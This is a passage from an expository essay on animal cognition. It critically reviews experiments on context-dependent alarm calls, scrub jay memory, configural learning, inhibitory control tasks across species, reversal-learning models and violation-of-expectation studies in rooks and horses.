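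Fischer's group also flew a drone over green monkeys, close West African relatives of vervets. The monkeys had never encountered a drone, yet they gave calls very similar to the vervets' eagle alarms. This suggests that the link between an aerial threat and a particular call is largely inborn. The monkeys were more flexible as listeners, scanning the sky when the researchers played the sound of the drone over the following days. If Fischer is right, listeners are a better place than callers to look for context sensitivity.

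But listeners do not always respond as the 1980 experiment suggests. For *Alarm calls of vervet monkeys*, Ducheminsky (2013) played alarm calls to vervets in South Africa and recorded what they did in the next ten seconds. Of 154 listeners, 22 took evasive action that suited the predator, 18 took evasive action that did not, and 114 took none. The most common first response was to look towards the loudspeaker. The published version of the study, *Responses of vervet monkeys in large troops to terrestrial and aerial predator* (Ducheminsky, Henzi and Barrett, 2014), suggests that group size may explain the difference. These groups were almost twice as large as the Kenyan ones, so listeners were often further from the caller, and more distant listeners were less likely to flee.

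The South African results weaken the claim that each call has a fixed meaning that listeners act on immediately. They are compatible with context sensitivity, because a monkey that looks at the caller may be seeking more information. Ducheminsky also describes a simpler account by Michael Owren and Drew Rendall, in which an alarm call startles the listener, who learns by classical conditioning what usually follows.

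### The same call in different situations

More recent experiments come closer to holding the cue fixed. Male vervets in South Africa bark at predators on the ground and during fights with neighbouring groups. In *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys*, Deshpande, van de Waal and Zuberbühler (2023) played each of eight adult females the same recording of a male's bark twice, once during a fight between groups and once when no other group was near. During the fights, the researchers chose females that were feeding, resting or grooming at least 30 metres from the front line.

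The females looked towards the loudspeaker for less time during the fights and were less vigilant. Half startled at the bark when no other group was near, and none did during a fight. The natural interpretation is that the females attributed the bark to the fight, so they had no need to look for a predator. However, a fight is also noisy, and the females may have paid less attention to all sounds. Playing a neutral sound in both situations would separate these explanations.

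Deshpande had earlier seen the context mislead listeners. While two other groups were fighting, a jackal stalked a monkey that wasn't taking part. Several monkeys at the front saw the jackal and barked at it, but those away from the fighting hardly reacted, and the stalked monkey escaped up a tree only at the last moment. We would expect this mistake from monkeys that treat barks during a fight as part of the fight, though a single observation can't rule out that they were distracted.

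Arnold and Zuberbühler (2013), in *Female Putty-Nosed Monkeys Use Experimentally Altered Contextual Information to Disambiguate the Cause*, measured the effect of context by itself. Male putty-nosed monkeys give "hack" calls to both eagles and falling trees. The researchers played hacks to six females in Nigeria, either alone or after a recording of a falling tree or an eagle's shrieks. In the 20 seconds after the hacks, the females looked up for a median of 6.2 seconds if they had heard hacks alone, 0.4 seconds if they had heard the tree first, and 0.9 seconds if they had heard the eagle first. They looked up for about 1.5 seconds after either the tree or the eagle sound without hacks.

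If the females had simply added their response to the tree to their response to the hacks, they would have looked up more, but they looked up less. Arnold and Zuberbühler infer that the females learned from the earlier sound why the male was calling and, in the eagle's case, where the danger was. But because both sounds had much the same effect, any loud noise shortly before the hacks might also have reduced the response. The experiment did not include a neutral noise to test this.

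Context had a more limited effect in green monkeys. In *Meaning attribution in the West African green monkey*, Price and Fischer (2013) showed ten monkeys a model leopard or snake and, within the next hour, played them alarm calls that other monkeys had given to one of these models. The monkeys were more likely to climb high into a tree after leopard calls. The model they had seen did not significantly affect this, but it did affect how long they stayed there. Recent experience may therefore have influenced their later behaviour more than their immediate reaction.

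### What, where and when scrub jays store food

For birds that hide food, the relevant context can be the passage of time. As *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* recounts, Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson showed in 1998 that scrub jays could remember what food they had stored, where, and how long ago. They tested the jays with peanuts, which keep well, and wax worms, which the jays prefer but which decay.

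Each jay stored one food in one side of a sand-filled tray and, 120 hours later, the other food in the other side. Four hours after that, it could search both sides. Worms stored second were then 4 hours old and should still have been fresh, while worms stored first were 124 hours old. Before the test, the experimenters removed all the food and replaced the sand, so the birds had to rely on memory.

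Three groups of birds had learned different things about old worms in earlier trials. The table shows the percentage of birds that searched the worm side first.

| Group | What happened to old worms in earlier trials | Worms stored 4 hours ago | Worms stored 124 hours ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrade | They decayed | 80% | 0% |
| Replenish | The experimenters replaced them with fresh ones | 100% | 100% |
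| Pilfer | The experimenters took them away | 100% | 71% |

The groups were small, with 17 birds in the analysis, but the first two differed greatly. The Replenish group still went to the worm side after 124 hours, so faster forgetting of worms does not explain why the Degrade group switched to peanuts.

A preference for recent stores, whatever they contained, could also explain the Degrade group's choices, because in the test one food was always old when the other was recent. The Replenish group shows that jays do not have this preference automatically, but birds that had found decayed worms in old stores might have learned it. Giving the birds a choice between worms and peanuts of the same age, again with the food removed, would test this explanation. If they chose worms when both were recent and peanuts when both were old, a general preference for recent stores could not explain their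 choices.

Later work makes a simple preference a less likely explanation. *Episodic Memory in Animals* (2024) reports that jays also take into account how quickly different foods decay and who was watching when they hid the food. Invertebrates may have this ability too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cuttlefish appear to keep track of what they have eaten, where and when, although their lineage split from that of scrub jays more than 550 million years ago.

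### Negative patterning and configural learning

The main alternative to a cognitive explanation of these results is configural learning, or learning about combinations of stimuli. A task called negative patterning shows how simple this learning can be. Food follows cue A alone and cue B alone, but not A and B together, so the animal has to respond to either cue alone and hold back when both appear.

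An animal that adds up the values of separate cues cannot learn to respond to cues A and B when each appears alone but not when they appear together. Suppose that food follows A alone and B alone but never the two together, that these three kinds of trial are equally common, and that the cues are equally noticeable. If food supports an associative strength of up to 100, then under the Rescorla-Wagner rule A and B end up with the same strength, V. Cue A gains in proportion to 100 − V when it appears alone and loses in proportion to 2V when it appears with B. These changes balance when V is about 33. The two cues together then have a strength of about 67, so the animal responds twice as strongly to the combination as to either cue alone.

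One extra unit solves the problem. It becomes active only when A and B occur together, and it has a strength of its own.

| Trial | Combined strength | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 100 | Food |
| B alone | 100 | Food |
| A and B together | 100 + 100 − 200 = 0 | No food |

The same learning rule can find these values. When A and B appear together without food, both cues and the extra unit lose strength. A and B recover on the trials where they appear alone. The extra unit has no such trials, so its strength keeps falling until it is negative enough to cancel the other two.

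Honeybees can learn a task called negative patterning. In 2001, Nina Deisig, Martin Giurfa and colleagues gave bees sugar water after each of two odours but not after a mixture of them. The bees learned to extend their tongues more often to the single odours than to the mixture. An animal that succeeds at this task is doing more than adding up separate cues, but a very small addition to an associative model is enough to explain its success.

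The same addition could explain much of the evidence from monkeys. A vervet might have one unit for an eagle call heard in a tree and another for the same call heard on the ground, each linked to a different escape. The weakness of this explanation is that the animal would have to learn each combination separately. Ten calls in ten situations would require a hundred units, and the animal would have a specific response to a new combination only if it resembled a familiar one.

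### Occasion setting

Associative learning can also produce context sensitivity through occasion setting, in which one stimulus signals whether another will be followed by a reward. For example, if food follows a tone only on trials where a light has first come on and gone off, rats learn to respond to the tone only on those trials.

The light seems to work more like a switch that determines whether the rat responds to the tone than like a signal for food. If the light were simply a signal for food that added to the response to the tone, showing it to the rat many times without food should remove the effect. In experiments in the 1980s, Robert Rescorla and Peter Holland found that the effect often survived this treatment.

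Occasion setting fits the experiments with ambiguous calls well. A fight with a neighbouring group could suppress the usual response to a bark, and the sound of a falling tree could do the same for hacks. The monkeys had probably encountered both combinations before. Price and Fischer also point out that conditioned responses in the laboratory depend on context, so a call can be a conditioned stimulus and still produce different responses in different situations.

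### Extending to new cues and new contexts

An animal can respond to familiar cues in familiar contexts through configural learning or occasion setting, without learning a general rule about how a context changes the meaning of cues. Tests with new combinations of cue and context better distinguish these explanations. An animal that has learned the general rule should apply it to a new cue the first time, before reward or punishment can teach it the answer.

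The rat with two chambers could take such a test. Suppose it has learned many pairs of cues like the tone and the light, and whatever brings food in one chamber never does so in the other. The experimenter then introduces a buzzer in the striped chamber, where it brings no food, and later sounds it in the plain chamber for the first time. A rat that has learned that the chambers reverse the outcomes should expect food, whereas one that has stored only particular combinations of cue and chamber has no reason to, and will expect nothing if it generalises from the striped chamber. The experimenter should also sound a new cue in the plain chamber, to check whether the rat responds to anything unfamiliar there.

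Transfer to a new cue does not rule out every associative explanation. Occasion setters can affect cues that the experimenter never paired with them, although in many experiments the effect was strongest when another occasion setter had already controlled the new cue. A strong test would therefore use a cue that no occasion setter has controlled before.

By this standard, the vervets' different escapes on the ground and in trees do little to decide between the explanations, because wild monkeys have had years to learn them. The spread of distrust from false wrrs to chutters is more informative, since the listener had not heard that monkey give false chutters. The best evidence comes from a 2003 experiment in which Clayton and colleagues let scrub jays store crickets and then, before the birds could recover them, gave them new information about how fast crickets decay. The jays reversed their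 earlier preferences when they came to search, so they must have combined the new information with what they remembered. An associative explanation would have to show how learning about some crickets could change a bird's response to others it had already hidden, but only to those old enough to have decayed.

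## Testing inhibition

After the scrub jays learned how fast crickets decay, they had to hold back from searching first in the places they would otherwise have preferred. This is inhibition, the sixth indicator on Buckner's list. Researchers use the word for at least three abilities: withholding a movement, abandoning a learned rule, and passing up a small reward now to get a larger one later. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a 2025 review, classifies 61% of the 182 tasks in its sample as tests of withholding a movement. An animal can do well at one task and badly at another, so it matters which task a species has passed.

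### The four main tasks

The cylinder task tests whether an animal can resist reaching straight for food it can see. It goes back to the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, who watched animals try to reach a goal behind a wire fence. According to *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, his dogs and chimpanzees usually went round the fence, while his chickens often tried to go straight through it. In the modern version, an experimenter hides food in the middle of an opaque tube, and the animal learns to take it from one of the open ends. The experimenter then swaps the tube for a transparent one, so the animal can see the food through the wall but still has to go round to an end. Most studies give each animal ten trials and count a trial as correct if it gets the food without first touching the outside of the tube.

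Training with the opaque tube shows that the animal knows the way in, so a later reach into the wall suggests that the sight of the food overrode what it had learned. In *Motor self-regulation in goats (Capra aegagrus hircus) in a detour-reaching task* (Langbein, 2018), 20 dwarf goats were correct on 62.5% of trials. In most of the other trials, the goat set off towards an open end, then changed direction and briefly touched the wall near the food before going round.

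Success is limited evidence about the process behind it. Training rewards the animal for going to the ends of a tube, and this habit could carry over to another tube of the same shape. If so, a correct trial shows only that the habit was stronger than the attraction of the visible food, and associative learning can explain that.

The A-not-B task, which Jean Piaget designed for human infants, tests whether an animal can abandon a habit when it sees that the situation has changed. The animal finds food under container A several times. The experimenter moves the food to container B while the animal watches, then lets it choose. The typical error is to look under A.

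The 2025 review describes the A-not-B task as a simplified form of reversal learning, in which the rewarded and unrewarded options swap places once the animal has learned which is which. *Using repeatability of performance within and across contexts* (2023) gives the reversal learning procedure for great-tailed grackles. A bird chooses between two containers of different colours, one of which holds food. Once it has chosen the right colour on at least 17 of 20 trials, the experimenters move the food to the other colour and measure how long the bird takes to reach 17 out of 20 again. The bird discovers the change only by choosing the old colour and finding no food. In the A-not-B task, the animal sees the food move, but it has to follow the experimenter's hands and remember where the food went.

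Delay of gratification tasks give an animal a choice between a reward now and a better one later. In an accumulation task, pieces of food pile up for as long as the animal refrains from eating. In an exchange task, the animal has to give up a less valuable item to get a better one later. Experimenters record how long the animal will wait or, if it chooses between two options, the delay at which it stops preferring the larger one.

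Small details of a test can affect the result. *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots* (2021) notes that waiting may be harder when the animal can't see the delayed reward. It describes a rotating tray that carries two foods towards the animal one after the other, both in view, and stops as soon as the animal takes one.

### The comparison of 36 species

*The evolution of self-control* (MacLean, Hare and colleagues, 2014) compared 567 animals of 36 species on the cylinder and A-not-B tasks. Absolute brain volume best predicted a species' performance, and accounted for much more of the variation than brain volume adjusted for body mass. Among primates, species with broader diets did better, but species that live in larger groups did not.

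Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of “self-control”*, objected that neither task measures self-control, which he defines as the ability to get a more valuable outcome by tolerating a longer delay or greater effort. A test of it needs at least two options that the animal knows about, a preference for one when all else is equal, and a longer delay or greater effort to get the preferred one. The cylinder task has no second option, because an animal that reaches straight for the food hits the wall and gets nothing, rather than a smaller reward sooner.

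Beran preferred a study in which Stevens compared how long 13 primate species would wait for a larger reward. Species that scored higher on a combined measure of body mass, absolute brain size, lifespan and home range waited longer. Brain size relative to the body and social group size did not predict waiting time.

An animal may point at the larger reward just because it is larger, so this choice is not always evidence of self-control. The hybrid delay task checks for this. After the animal chooses the larger option, the pieces arrive one at a time, and eating any of them ends the trial. Capuchin monkeys often chose the larger option but started eating before they had collected as much as the smaller option offered. Chimpanzees were better at waiting.

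Capuchins scored 96% on the cylinder task. If we took that as a measure of self-control, we would expect them to be good at waiting too. Buckner's indicator covers holding back any strong response, whether or not a better reward comes later, so the cylinder and A-not-B tasks are still relevant to it despite Beran's objection.

### Crows, great tits and parrots

Only seven of the 36 species were birds. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) reports results on the cylinder task for three more bird species, all from the crow family. The five ravens were correct on every trial, as the chimpanzees had been, although a chimpanzee's brain is about 26 times as large as a raven's. The ten jackdaws averaged 97% and the ten New Caledonian crows 92%. Brain volume still predicted performance among the birds, but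 it clearly can't be used to compare birds with apes.

Great tits have much smaller brains still. Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018), in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, divided 33 wild-caught birds into three groups. One group had a transparent cylinder in the home cage from two days before training, another had a small transparent wall, and the third had neither. The birds with the cylinder later scored 80%. The other two groups scored nearly the same, averaging 61%.

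| Species | Correct on the cylinder task | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 |
| Gorilla | 94% | 490 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 |
| Great tit, used to a transparent cylinder | 80% | 0.4 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% | 89 |
| Great tit, not used to one | 61% | 0.4 |
| Zebra finch | 52% | 0.4 |
| Song sparrow | 27% | 1.1 |

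Two days with a plastic tube made a difference of nearly 20 percentage points, as large as many of the differences between species. An animal that has never encountered a transparent tube may reach for the food because it doesn't know a wall is in the way. The crows, ravens and jackdaws had lived with transparent objects since they were young. Kabadayi and colleagues re-examined the individual trials from the 2014 study and found that zebra finches, two kinds of sparrow and orange-winged amazons had improved over the ten trials, as we would expect if they were still learning about the tube.

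Even the experienced great tits were still learning during the test. Only three of the 11 were correct on the first trial, though the rest soon succeeded. Their 80% score therefore depends on how quickly they learned from bumping into the wall as well as on how well they held back. The study's title claims more than this result supports.

Parrots are a harder case, because they do well on many other cognitive tests. Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017), in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, tested 38 parrots of four species and found an average score of only 45%. The birds had spent two months interacting with people through holes in a transparent panel, so lack of experience does not obviously explain the result. But parrots explore objects with their beaks and tongues, and some of their touches were far from the food. The researchers therefore rescored the trials, counting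 only touches in the part of the tube that held the food.

| Species | Correct, counting every touch as an error | Correct, counting only touches near the food |
|---|---|---|
| Great green macaw | 59% | 77% |
| Blue-throated macaw | 51% | 67% |
| African grey parrot | 34% | 35% |
| Blue-headed macaw | 33% | 36% |

Exploration explains many of the errors in the first two species and almost none in the others. The scoring rule also affects comparisons between studies. Langbein counted only touches near the food, so the goats' 62.5% is not comparable with scores that count every touch.

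In tests of waiting, parrots, apes and members of the crow family tolerate longer delays than most other animals tested, so parrots' low scores on this task do not imply that they are impulsive in general. How best to measure the ability to wait is still an open question, according to *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* (Miller, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019).

### Which animals pass the A-not-B task

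Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates*, reanalysed the data from the 36 species and concluded that only anthropoid primates (monkeys and apes) scored above chance on the A-not-B task. They take this as support for Passingham and Wise's proposal that self-control depends on the frontal pole, a brain region found only in anthropoids. Unlike Beran, they class the A-not-B task with tests of waiting, because scores on the two were correlated across seven primate species.

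The 2014 version of the task had three containers, so an animal choosing at random would be right a third of the time. The middle container never held food, so an animal that had learned to ignore it and chose randomly between the other two would be right half the time. Anthropoids were right more often than either of these chance rates.

The evidence about other animals is very thin. Dunbar and Shultz compared species averages. The degrees of freedom in their tests are one fewer than the number of species, which implies 14 anthropoid species, six prosimians (lemurs and their relatives), three birds and one rodent. The legend to one of their figures gives larger numbers, including 11 birds and four rodents, but its counts for this task add up to 51 species, and MacLean and colleagues tested only 36.

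Three species of bird are too few for a failure to find above-chance performance to mean much. This kind of test can't be done with only one rodent species, because it relies on variation between species. The result is good evidence that anthropoids as a group can pass the task, but poor evidence that no other animals can.

The task itself also had problems. Kabadayi and colleagues chose to leave it out of their study of crows, partly because each animal in the 2014 comparison had received only one test trial. They also objected to counting a search under the middle container as a failure of inhibition, since the animals had never formed a habit of looking there. They cite an experiment by Jelbert and colleagues in which New Caledonian crows did significantly better after training to follow the movements of a human hand. An untrained crow that chooses the wrong container may therefore not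 have noticed where the food went.

Not all anthropoids pass the A-not-B task. Kaigaishi and Yamamoto (2024), in *Higher eigenvector centrality in grooming network is linked to better inhibitory control task performance*, gave 86 free-ranging Japanese macaques five trials each. The macaques chose correctly 37% of the time, which was not reliably different from the 33% expected by chance. Individuals varied widely, so some may have been able to do the task despite the low average.

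On the cylinder task, 119 macaques averaged 54%, compared with 80% for the closely related rhesus macaques in the 2014 study. Kaigaishi and Yamamoto worked outdoors with monkeys that were free to leave, which may explain some of the gap. The task has no obvious chance level, so a score of 54% doesn't mean the macaques were barely above chance. Dunbar and Shultz use 50% as chance, but an animal with no control over its reach would go straight for the food nearly every time and score close to 0%.

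Whether a species shows inhibition can depend on the task. The seven Asian elephants in the 2014 study failed the A-not-B task, but *Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) demonstrate inhibitory control in a detour task* reports that the species can inhibit a direct reach.

### Motivation, body form and training

*Do detour tasks provide accurate assays of inhibitory control?* (van Horik, Langley and colleagues, 2018) gave pheasants both a transparent cylinder and a flat transparent barrier, and found that experience with either improved performance on the other. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* (2022), a study of wild birds, lists body condition, fear of new things and persistence as other influences on performance in detour tasks.

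Motivation is difficult to equalise across species, so two species with the same score may have faced very different temptations. Langbein's goats had unlimited hay and worked for pieces of uncooked pasta. Isaksson and colleagues withheld live food from the great tits before each session, rewarded them with mealworms, and let them rest for 20 minutes between trials to keep them interested. The parrots worked for walnuts, which they got at no other time. A stronger appetite could lower a score by making the food harder to resist, or raise it by giving the animal more reason to attend to the problem.

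Body form matters because a monkey can reach into the tube with a hand, while a bird has to put its head inside. Researchers adjust the tube to the size of the animal, but this can introduce differences in shape. The tubes for the African grey parrots and blue-headed macaws were twice as long as they were wide, while those for the other two species, which scored higher, were less than one and a half times as long as wide. A longer, narrower tube might make the way in less obvious, though nobody has shown that the shape made a difference here.

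Longer training should have opposite effects in different tasks. More practice with the opaque cylinder strengthens the correct response, so the animal has less to overcome when it sees the food, whereas more practice with container A, or with the first colour in a reversal task, strengthens the response the animal must later abandon. Yet the standard for finishing training varies. The crows and parrots needed four correct trials out of five on the opaque cylinder, the great tits five successes in a row, and the goats six.

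An animal's performance on an inhibition test also depends on what it has practised. *Behavioral flexibility* (Lea, Chow and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments in which chimpanzees readily gave up a simple way of opening a puzzle box, using one of two handles, but were slower to give up a more complicated method that involved two doors and an obstacle. Comparing a species that has learned a simple response with one that has learned a complex sequence would confuse inhibition with the difficulty of what the animals had learned.

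### How a choice rule can look like flexibility

Reversal learning avoids the problem of transparent walls, and researchers often use it to measure how flexible an animal is. But a quick reversal doesn't have to come from better inhibition. Lea and colleagues show this with a model that separates what an animal has learned from what it does.

Each possible response has a strength, s, between 0 and 1, and the strengths add up to 1. The strength of a response changes each time the animal makes it:

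- If it brings a reward, s becomes (1 + a)s.
- If it brings nothing, s becomes (1 − b)s.

Here a and b are learning rates. After each change, the model rescales all the strengths so that they still add up to 1. A second rule turns strengths into choices. In a form equivalent to the one Lea and colleagues give, the probability of a response is proportional to:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + u)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a position on a bell curve into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. The rule converts a strength into a position, shifts it by u, and converts it back. When u is 0, the animal chooses each response with a probability equal to its strength. After rescaling, a negative u increases a dominant response's lead, and a positive u reduces it.

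Suppose three animals have learned the same response strengths, 0.64 for one response and 0.04 for each of nine others. The animal with u = −1 will choose the strongest response 91% of the time, the one with u = 0 will choose it 64% of the time, and the one with u = 1 will choose it only 31% of the time.

Lea and colleagues simulated learning with ten possible responses, only one of which was rewarded. Both learning rates were 0.1 throughout. Once the simulated animal had made the correct response on nine of ten successive tries, a different response became correct. The table shows averages over 1,000 simulations.

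| u | Responses needed for first learning | Strength of correct response at that point | Responses needed after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 66 | 0.64 | 86 |
| 0 | 95 | 0.82 | 130 |
| 1 | 167 | 0.98 | 193 |

The animal with u = −1 learns at the same rate as the animal with u = 1 and has no special mechanism for inhibition, yet it adapts to the switch in less than half as many responses, which makes it look much better at giving up an old habit. It adapts faster because it can meet the standard of nine out of ten while the correct response is still fairly weak. When the switch comes, it has less to unlearn, and the alternatives have kept more of their strength.

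The speed of reversal alone doesn't show whether an animal is good at abandoning a rule or quick to act on whatever it has learned. One safeguard is to compare the reversal with the first learning. In the simulations, the switch took about 30% more responses than first learning when u was −1, but only 15% more when u was 1. By that measure, the animal that seemed least flexible needed the smallest proportional increase in responses.

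The model leaves out a lot, including animals' tendency to repeat a response whether or not it is rewarded, and Lea and colleagues don't assume that their function exists in any brain. There is also evidence that reversal can depend on something besides general learning ability. Lea and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats isolated early in life solved a problem normally but were impaired when it was reversed. Dunbar and Shultz describe a study of macaques in which damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, or to regions connected with it slowed the animals' switch to the newly rewarded option.

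With real animals, researchers can try to separate learning from choice by analysing the whole sequence of decisions. *Risk-sensitive learning is a winning strategy for leading an urban invasion* (2024) does this for grackles. Its statistical model separately estimates how fast a bird revises what it knows about the two options and how strongly that knowledge drives its choices. Two birds that take equally long to reverse could differ on both.

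### Improvement over repeated reversals

In serial reversal learning, the experimenter keeps switching the rewarded option back and forth to see whether later reversals take less time than earlier ones. Lea and colleagues report that some researchers regard this as a better measure of flexibility than a single reversal, and have used it with poison frogs, squirrels and several members of the crow family.

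An animal that learns only how good each colour currently is wouldn't improve much from one reversal to the next. At the end of each phase it strongly prefers the rewarded colour, so every reversal starts from roughly the same point with the colours exchanged. A high learning rate or a negative u would make every reversal fast, but if these stay fixed, the tenth wouldn't be much faster than the second. Steady improvement therefore shows that experience has changed how the animal learns or chooses. It may have learned that a single failure means the food has moved, which would be good evidence of the rapid inhibition that Buckner thinks taste aversion lacks.

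Associative learning can still explain some kinds of improvement. The last trial could become a cue, so that an animal learns to choose blue when it remembers choosing red and finding nothing. This is a configural association, like those that can explain some sensitivity to context. The animal might also have learned to pay more attention to colour and less to position.

Testing the animals with a new pair of colours would help to separate these explanations. An animal that has learned only what to do after finding a red container empty has to start again with green and yellow. One that has learned a general rule will need to find out which new colour is rewarded, but should then switch after its first error when the experimenter moves the reward to the other colour. Better attention to colour might speed up learning with the new pair, but it wouldn't by itself make an animal switch after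 one error.

The usual scoring makes it hard to detect a switch after a single mistake. Grackles pass the serial task when they complete two reversals in a row in 50 trials or fewer each. A bird that switched after one mistake would still need at least 17 more trials to complete a reversal, while another could make more than a dozen mistakes and still pass. An animal's choice immediately after its first unrewarded trial is more informative. If it usually picks the other option, it has changed its behaviour before being rewarded for that option in that phase.

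## Testing whether expectations are formed and monitored

A grackle that tries the other colour after finding one container empty seems to have expected food and noticed that it was missing. Forming and monitoring expectations is the eighth indicator on Buckner's list. Reversal learning tests this only indirectly, through choices trained with food. A more direct method, which needs no training or reward, is to show the animal something that should not happen and measure how long it looks.

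### The violation-of-expectation method

Psychologists developed the violation-of-expectation method to study infants who are too young to speak. *The use of gaze to study cognition* describes it as a variation on preferential looking, in which researchers compare how long a subject looks at different images.

1. The experimenter familiarises the subject with a situation. In *Preverbal infants expect agents exhibiting counterintuitive capacities to gain access*, 24 infants repeatedly watched two characters cross a valley to reach a goal. One walked down and up again, and the other floated across.
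2. The subject then sees an outcome that fits the expectation under test and one that does not. Here the two characters met over a single reward, and either the floating one or the walking one got it. The outcomes should look as similar as possible in every other way.
3. The experimenter times the subject's looking by a fixed rule. In *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions*, each video froze on its last frame, and the trial ended when the infant had looked away for two seconds without a break, or after 30 seconds in total.
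4. Someone who doesn't know which outcome was on the screen scores the looking. A scorer who knew might count a doubtful glance as a look when it suited the hypothesis.
5. The experimenter checks whether the unexpected outcome is simply newer or more eye-catching. One way is to show both outcomes to subjects that have no reason to expect either.

The last step matters because researchers still disagree about why infants look longer, as *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* reports. Infants look longer at a ball that rolls off a table and hovers than at one that stops before the edge. They may have noticed that the hovering ball is impossible, or they may be searching for whatever holds it up. The two scenes also look different, so infants may just be attracted to a ball surrounded by empty space.

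### Rooks and unsupported objects

Bird and Emery (2009), in *Rooks perceive support relations similar to six-month-old babies*, adapted the method for seven hand-raised adult rooks. It is hard to tell where a bird is looking, so they used rooks' habit of peering through small holes. Each bird could look through a two-centimetre hole at a screen half a metre away. The screen showed four pictures of an object and a platform, two with possible arrangements and two with impossible ones, one at a time for a minute each.

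One experiment tested whether rooks expect an object to touch its support, by comparing a plastic cylinder on a wooden platform with one floating above it. Another tested the type of contact, with the platform either under the cylinder or against its side. A third varied the amount of contact, so that the platform lay under more than two-thirds of the cylinder's base or less than a third. The birds had often handled such cylinders on a wooden platform, and this experience took the place of familiarisation. The last experiment repeated the contact test, using a cork and a metal platform that the birds had never seen.

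Bird and Emery scored the videos frame by frame without knowing which picture the bird was viewing. The rooks looked longer at the impossible pictures in all four experiments. The table gives each comparison's p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the type of picture had no effect.

| Measure | Contact | Type of contact | Amount of contact | Contact, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
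| Average length of a look | 0.006 | 0.006 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Total looking time | 0.046 | 0.019 | < 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Length of first look | < 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.118 | 0.009 |
| Number of looks | 0.970 | 0.502 | 0.001 | 0.111 |

Buckner describes the rooks as looking longer and more often at the impossible pictures. They consistently looked longer, but they looked significantly more often only when the amount of contact varied. The same seven birds from one colony took part in every experiment, so the four results are not independent evidence about rooks in general.

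Novelty is the main rival explanation. The birds had often seen the cylinder resting on a platform, so the possible pictures may have bored them. The cork and metal platform make this less likely, because both objects were new in every picture. But Bird and Emery accept that the objects' position may still have been novel. A rook has seen many things resting on surfaces and few hanging in mid-air. Bird and Emery also used new objects only to test the need for contact, so the birds' experience with the cylinder could explain the results for the type and amount of contact.

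A picture of something unusual but possible, such as a cork hanging from a thread, would help to separate the explanations. Rooks that respond to unusual positions should look at it for about as long as at a floating cork, while rooks that expect objects to need support should not. *The development of support intuitions and object causality in juvenile Eurasian jays* shows how such a test can go wrong. The researchers gave some jays experience with string and later showed them pictures in which a string could have been holding up a piece of cheese. These birds looked longer at some of the pictures where the string offered support, although surprise should have made them look longer at the pictures where it did not. They may have been looking for a worm, because the researchers had earlier put worms on fruit hanging from a string to overcome the jays' fear of it.

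Bird and Emery conclude that rooks understand support better than chimpanzees, which in an earlier study responded to the presence and amount of contact but not its type. That comparison is weak because the chimpanzees watched moving events and the rooks saw still pictures. Longer looking also does not show that an animal can use its expectation. Rhesus monkeys look longer when food seems to have fallen through a solid shelf, yet when they search for food that has dropped out of sight, they make mistakes about which side of the shelf it is on.

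### What the expectation is about

Even a clear result would not show that an expectation is cognitive. Prediction error drives all learning in the Rescorla-Wagner model, so an animal that learned only by that rule would still register a missing reward as an error. Cognitive and associative explanations therefore both predict surprise.

Buckner reports that psychologists have two reasons for thinking looking experiments can exclude association. The animals learn the regularity without any reward, and the regularity seems too complex for associative learning. The lack of reward is a weak reason, because some associative models, such as the extended comparator hypothesis, store links between any events that occur close together. Complexity is a better reason, but only if the researcher can show which regularity the animal has learned.

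The content of the expectation is therefore more useful than the surprise. If an animal has expectations about an object it can no longer see, it must have kept some record of the object. If its expectation depends on several sources of information, it must be able to combine them. An animal that reacts correctly to something it has never encountered can't have learned the answer by repetition, so the rooks' response to the cork is more informative than their response to the familiar cylinder.

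The evidence on hidden objects is mixed. *Young domestic chicks spontaneously represent the absence of objects* reports that when chicks saw that an object was gone, they looked about 22% longer on average if they had reason to expect it to be there than if they did not, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.078). When an object appeared, they looked about 11% less if it was unexpected than if it was expected, a difference well within the range of chance. The two patterns differed significantly from each other, and human infants show a similar asymmetry. Still, looking times alone provide only modest evidence that chicks keep track of hidden objects, and none that they keep track of empty places.

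### Horses and multi-modality

Proops, McComb and Reby tested whether a horse's expectation can combine sight and sound. Their 24 subjects reacted more strongly when a recorded call did not match the horse they had just seen leave. In the University of Sussex's 2008 announcement, Proops points out that the other horse was already out of sight when the call came. The listener was therefore probably using a memory of that individual that covered more than one sense.

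Multi-modality is the fifth indicator on Buckner's list. Philosophers and psychologists have often taken it as a sign of central processing in a "common code" rather than processing tied to one sense. Buckner mentions navigating by sight, touch and smell together, and making complex tools, which requires an animal to coordinate what it sees with what it feels. He also notes that early problems with combining the senses predict wider cognitive deficits in humans and macaques.

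Simple novelty is a poor explanation of the horses' behaviour. Some calls may be more interesting than others because of how they sound, but an experimenter can control for this by using each call as a match on some trials and a mismatch on others. Even if the horses were reacting to the arrival of a second horse, they would have to connect the first horse's appearance with its voice to notice that the call came from a different horse, and making that connection is the ability under test.

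Association is a more serious alternative explanation. Horses that live together see and hear one another every day, so the sight of a companion could come to call up its voice. A different voice would then produce a prediction error. As Proops and colleagues argue, their experiment counts against association within a single sense, but conditioning often crosses the senses. Pavlov's dogs linked a sound with a taste, and nobody takes this as evidence of a common code. The horses' task was more demanding, since they had to remember which companion had just left, but a lasting link between two memories might be enough to explain their response.

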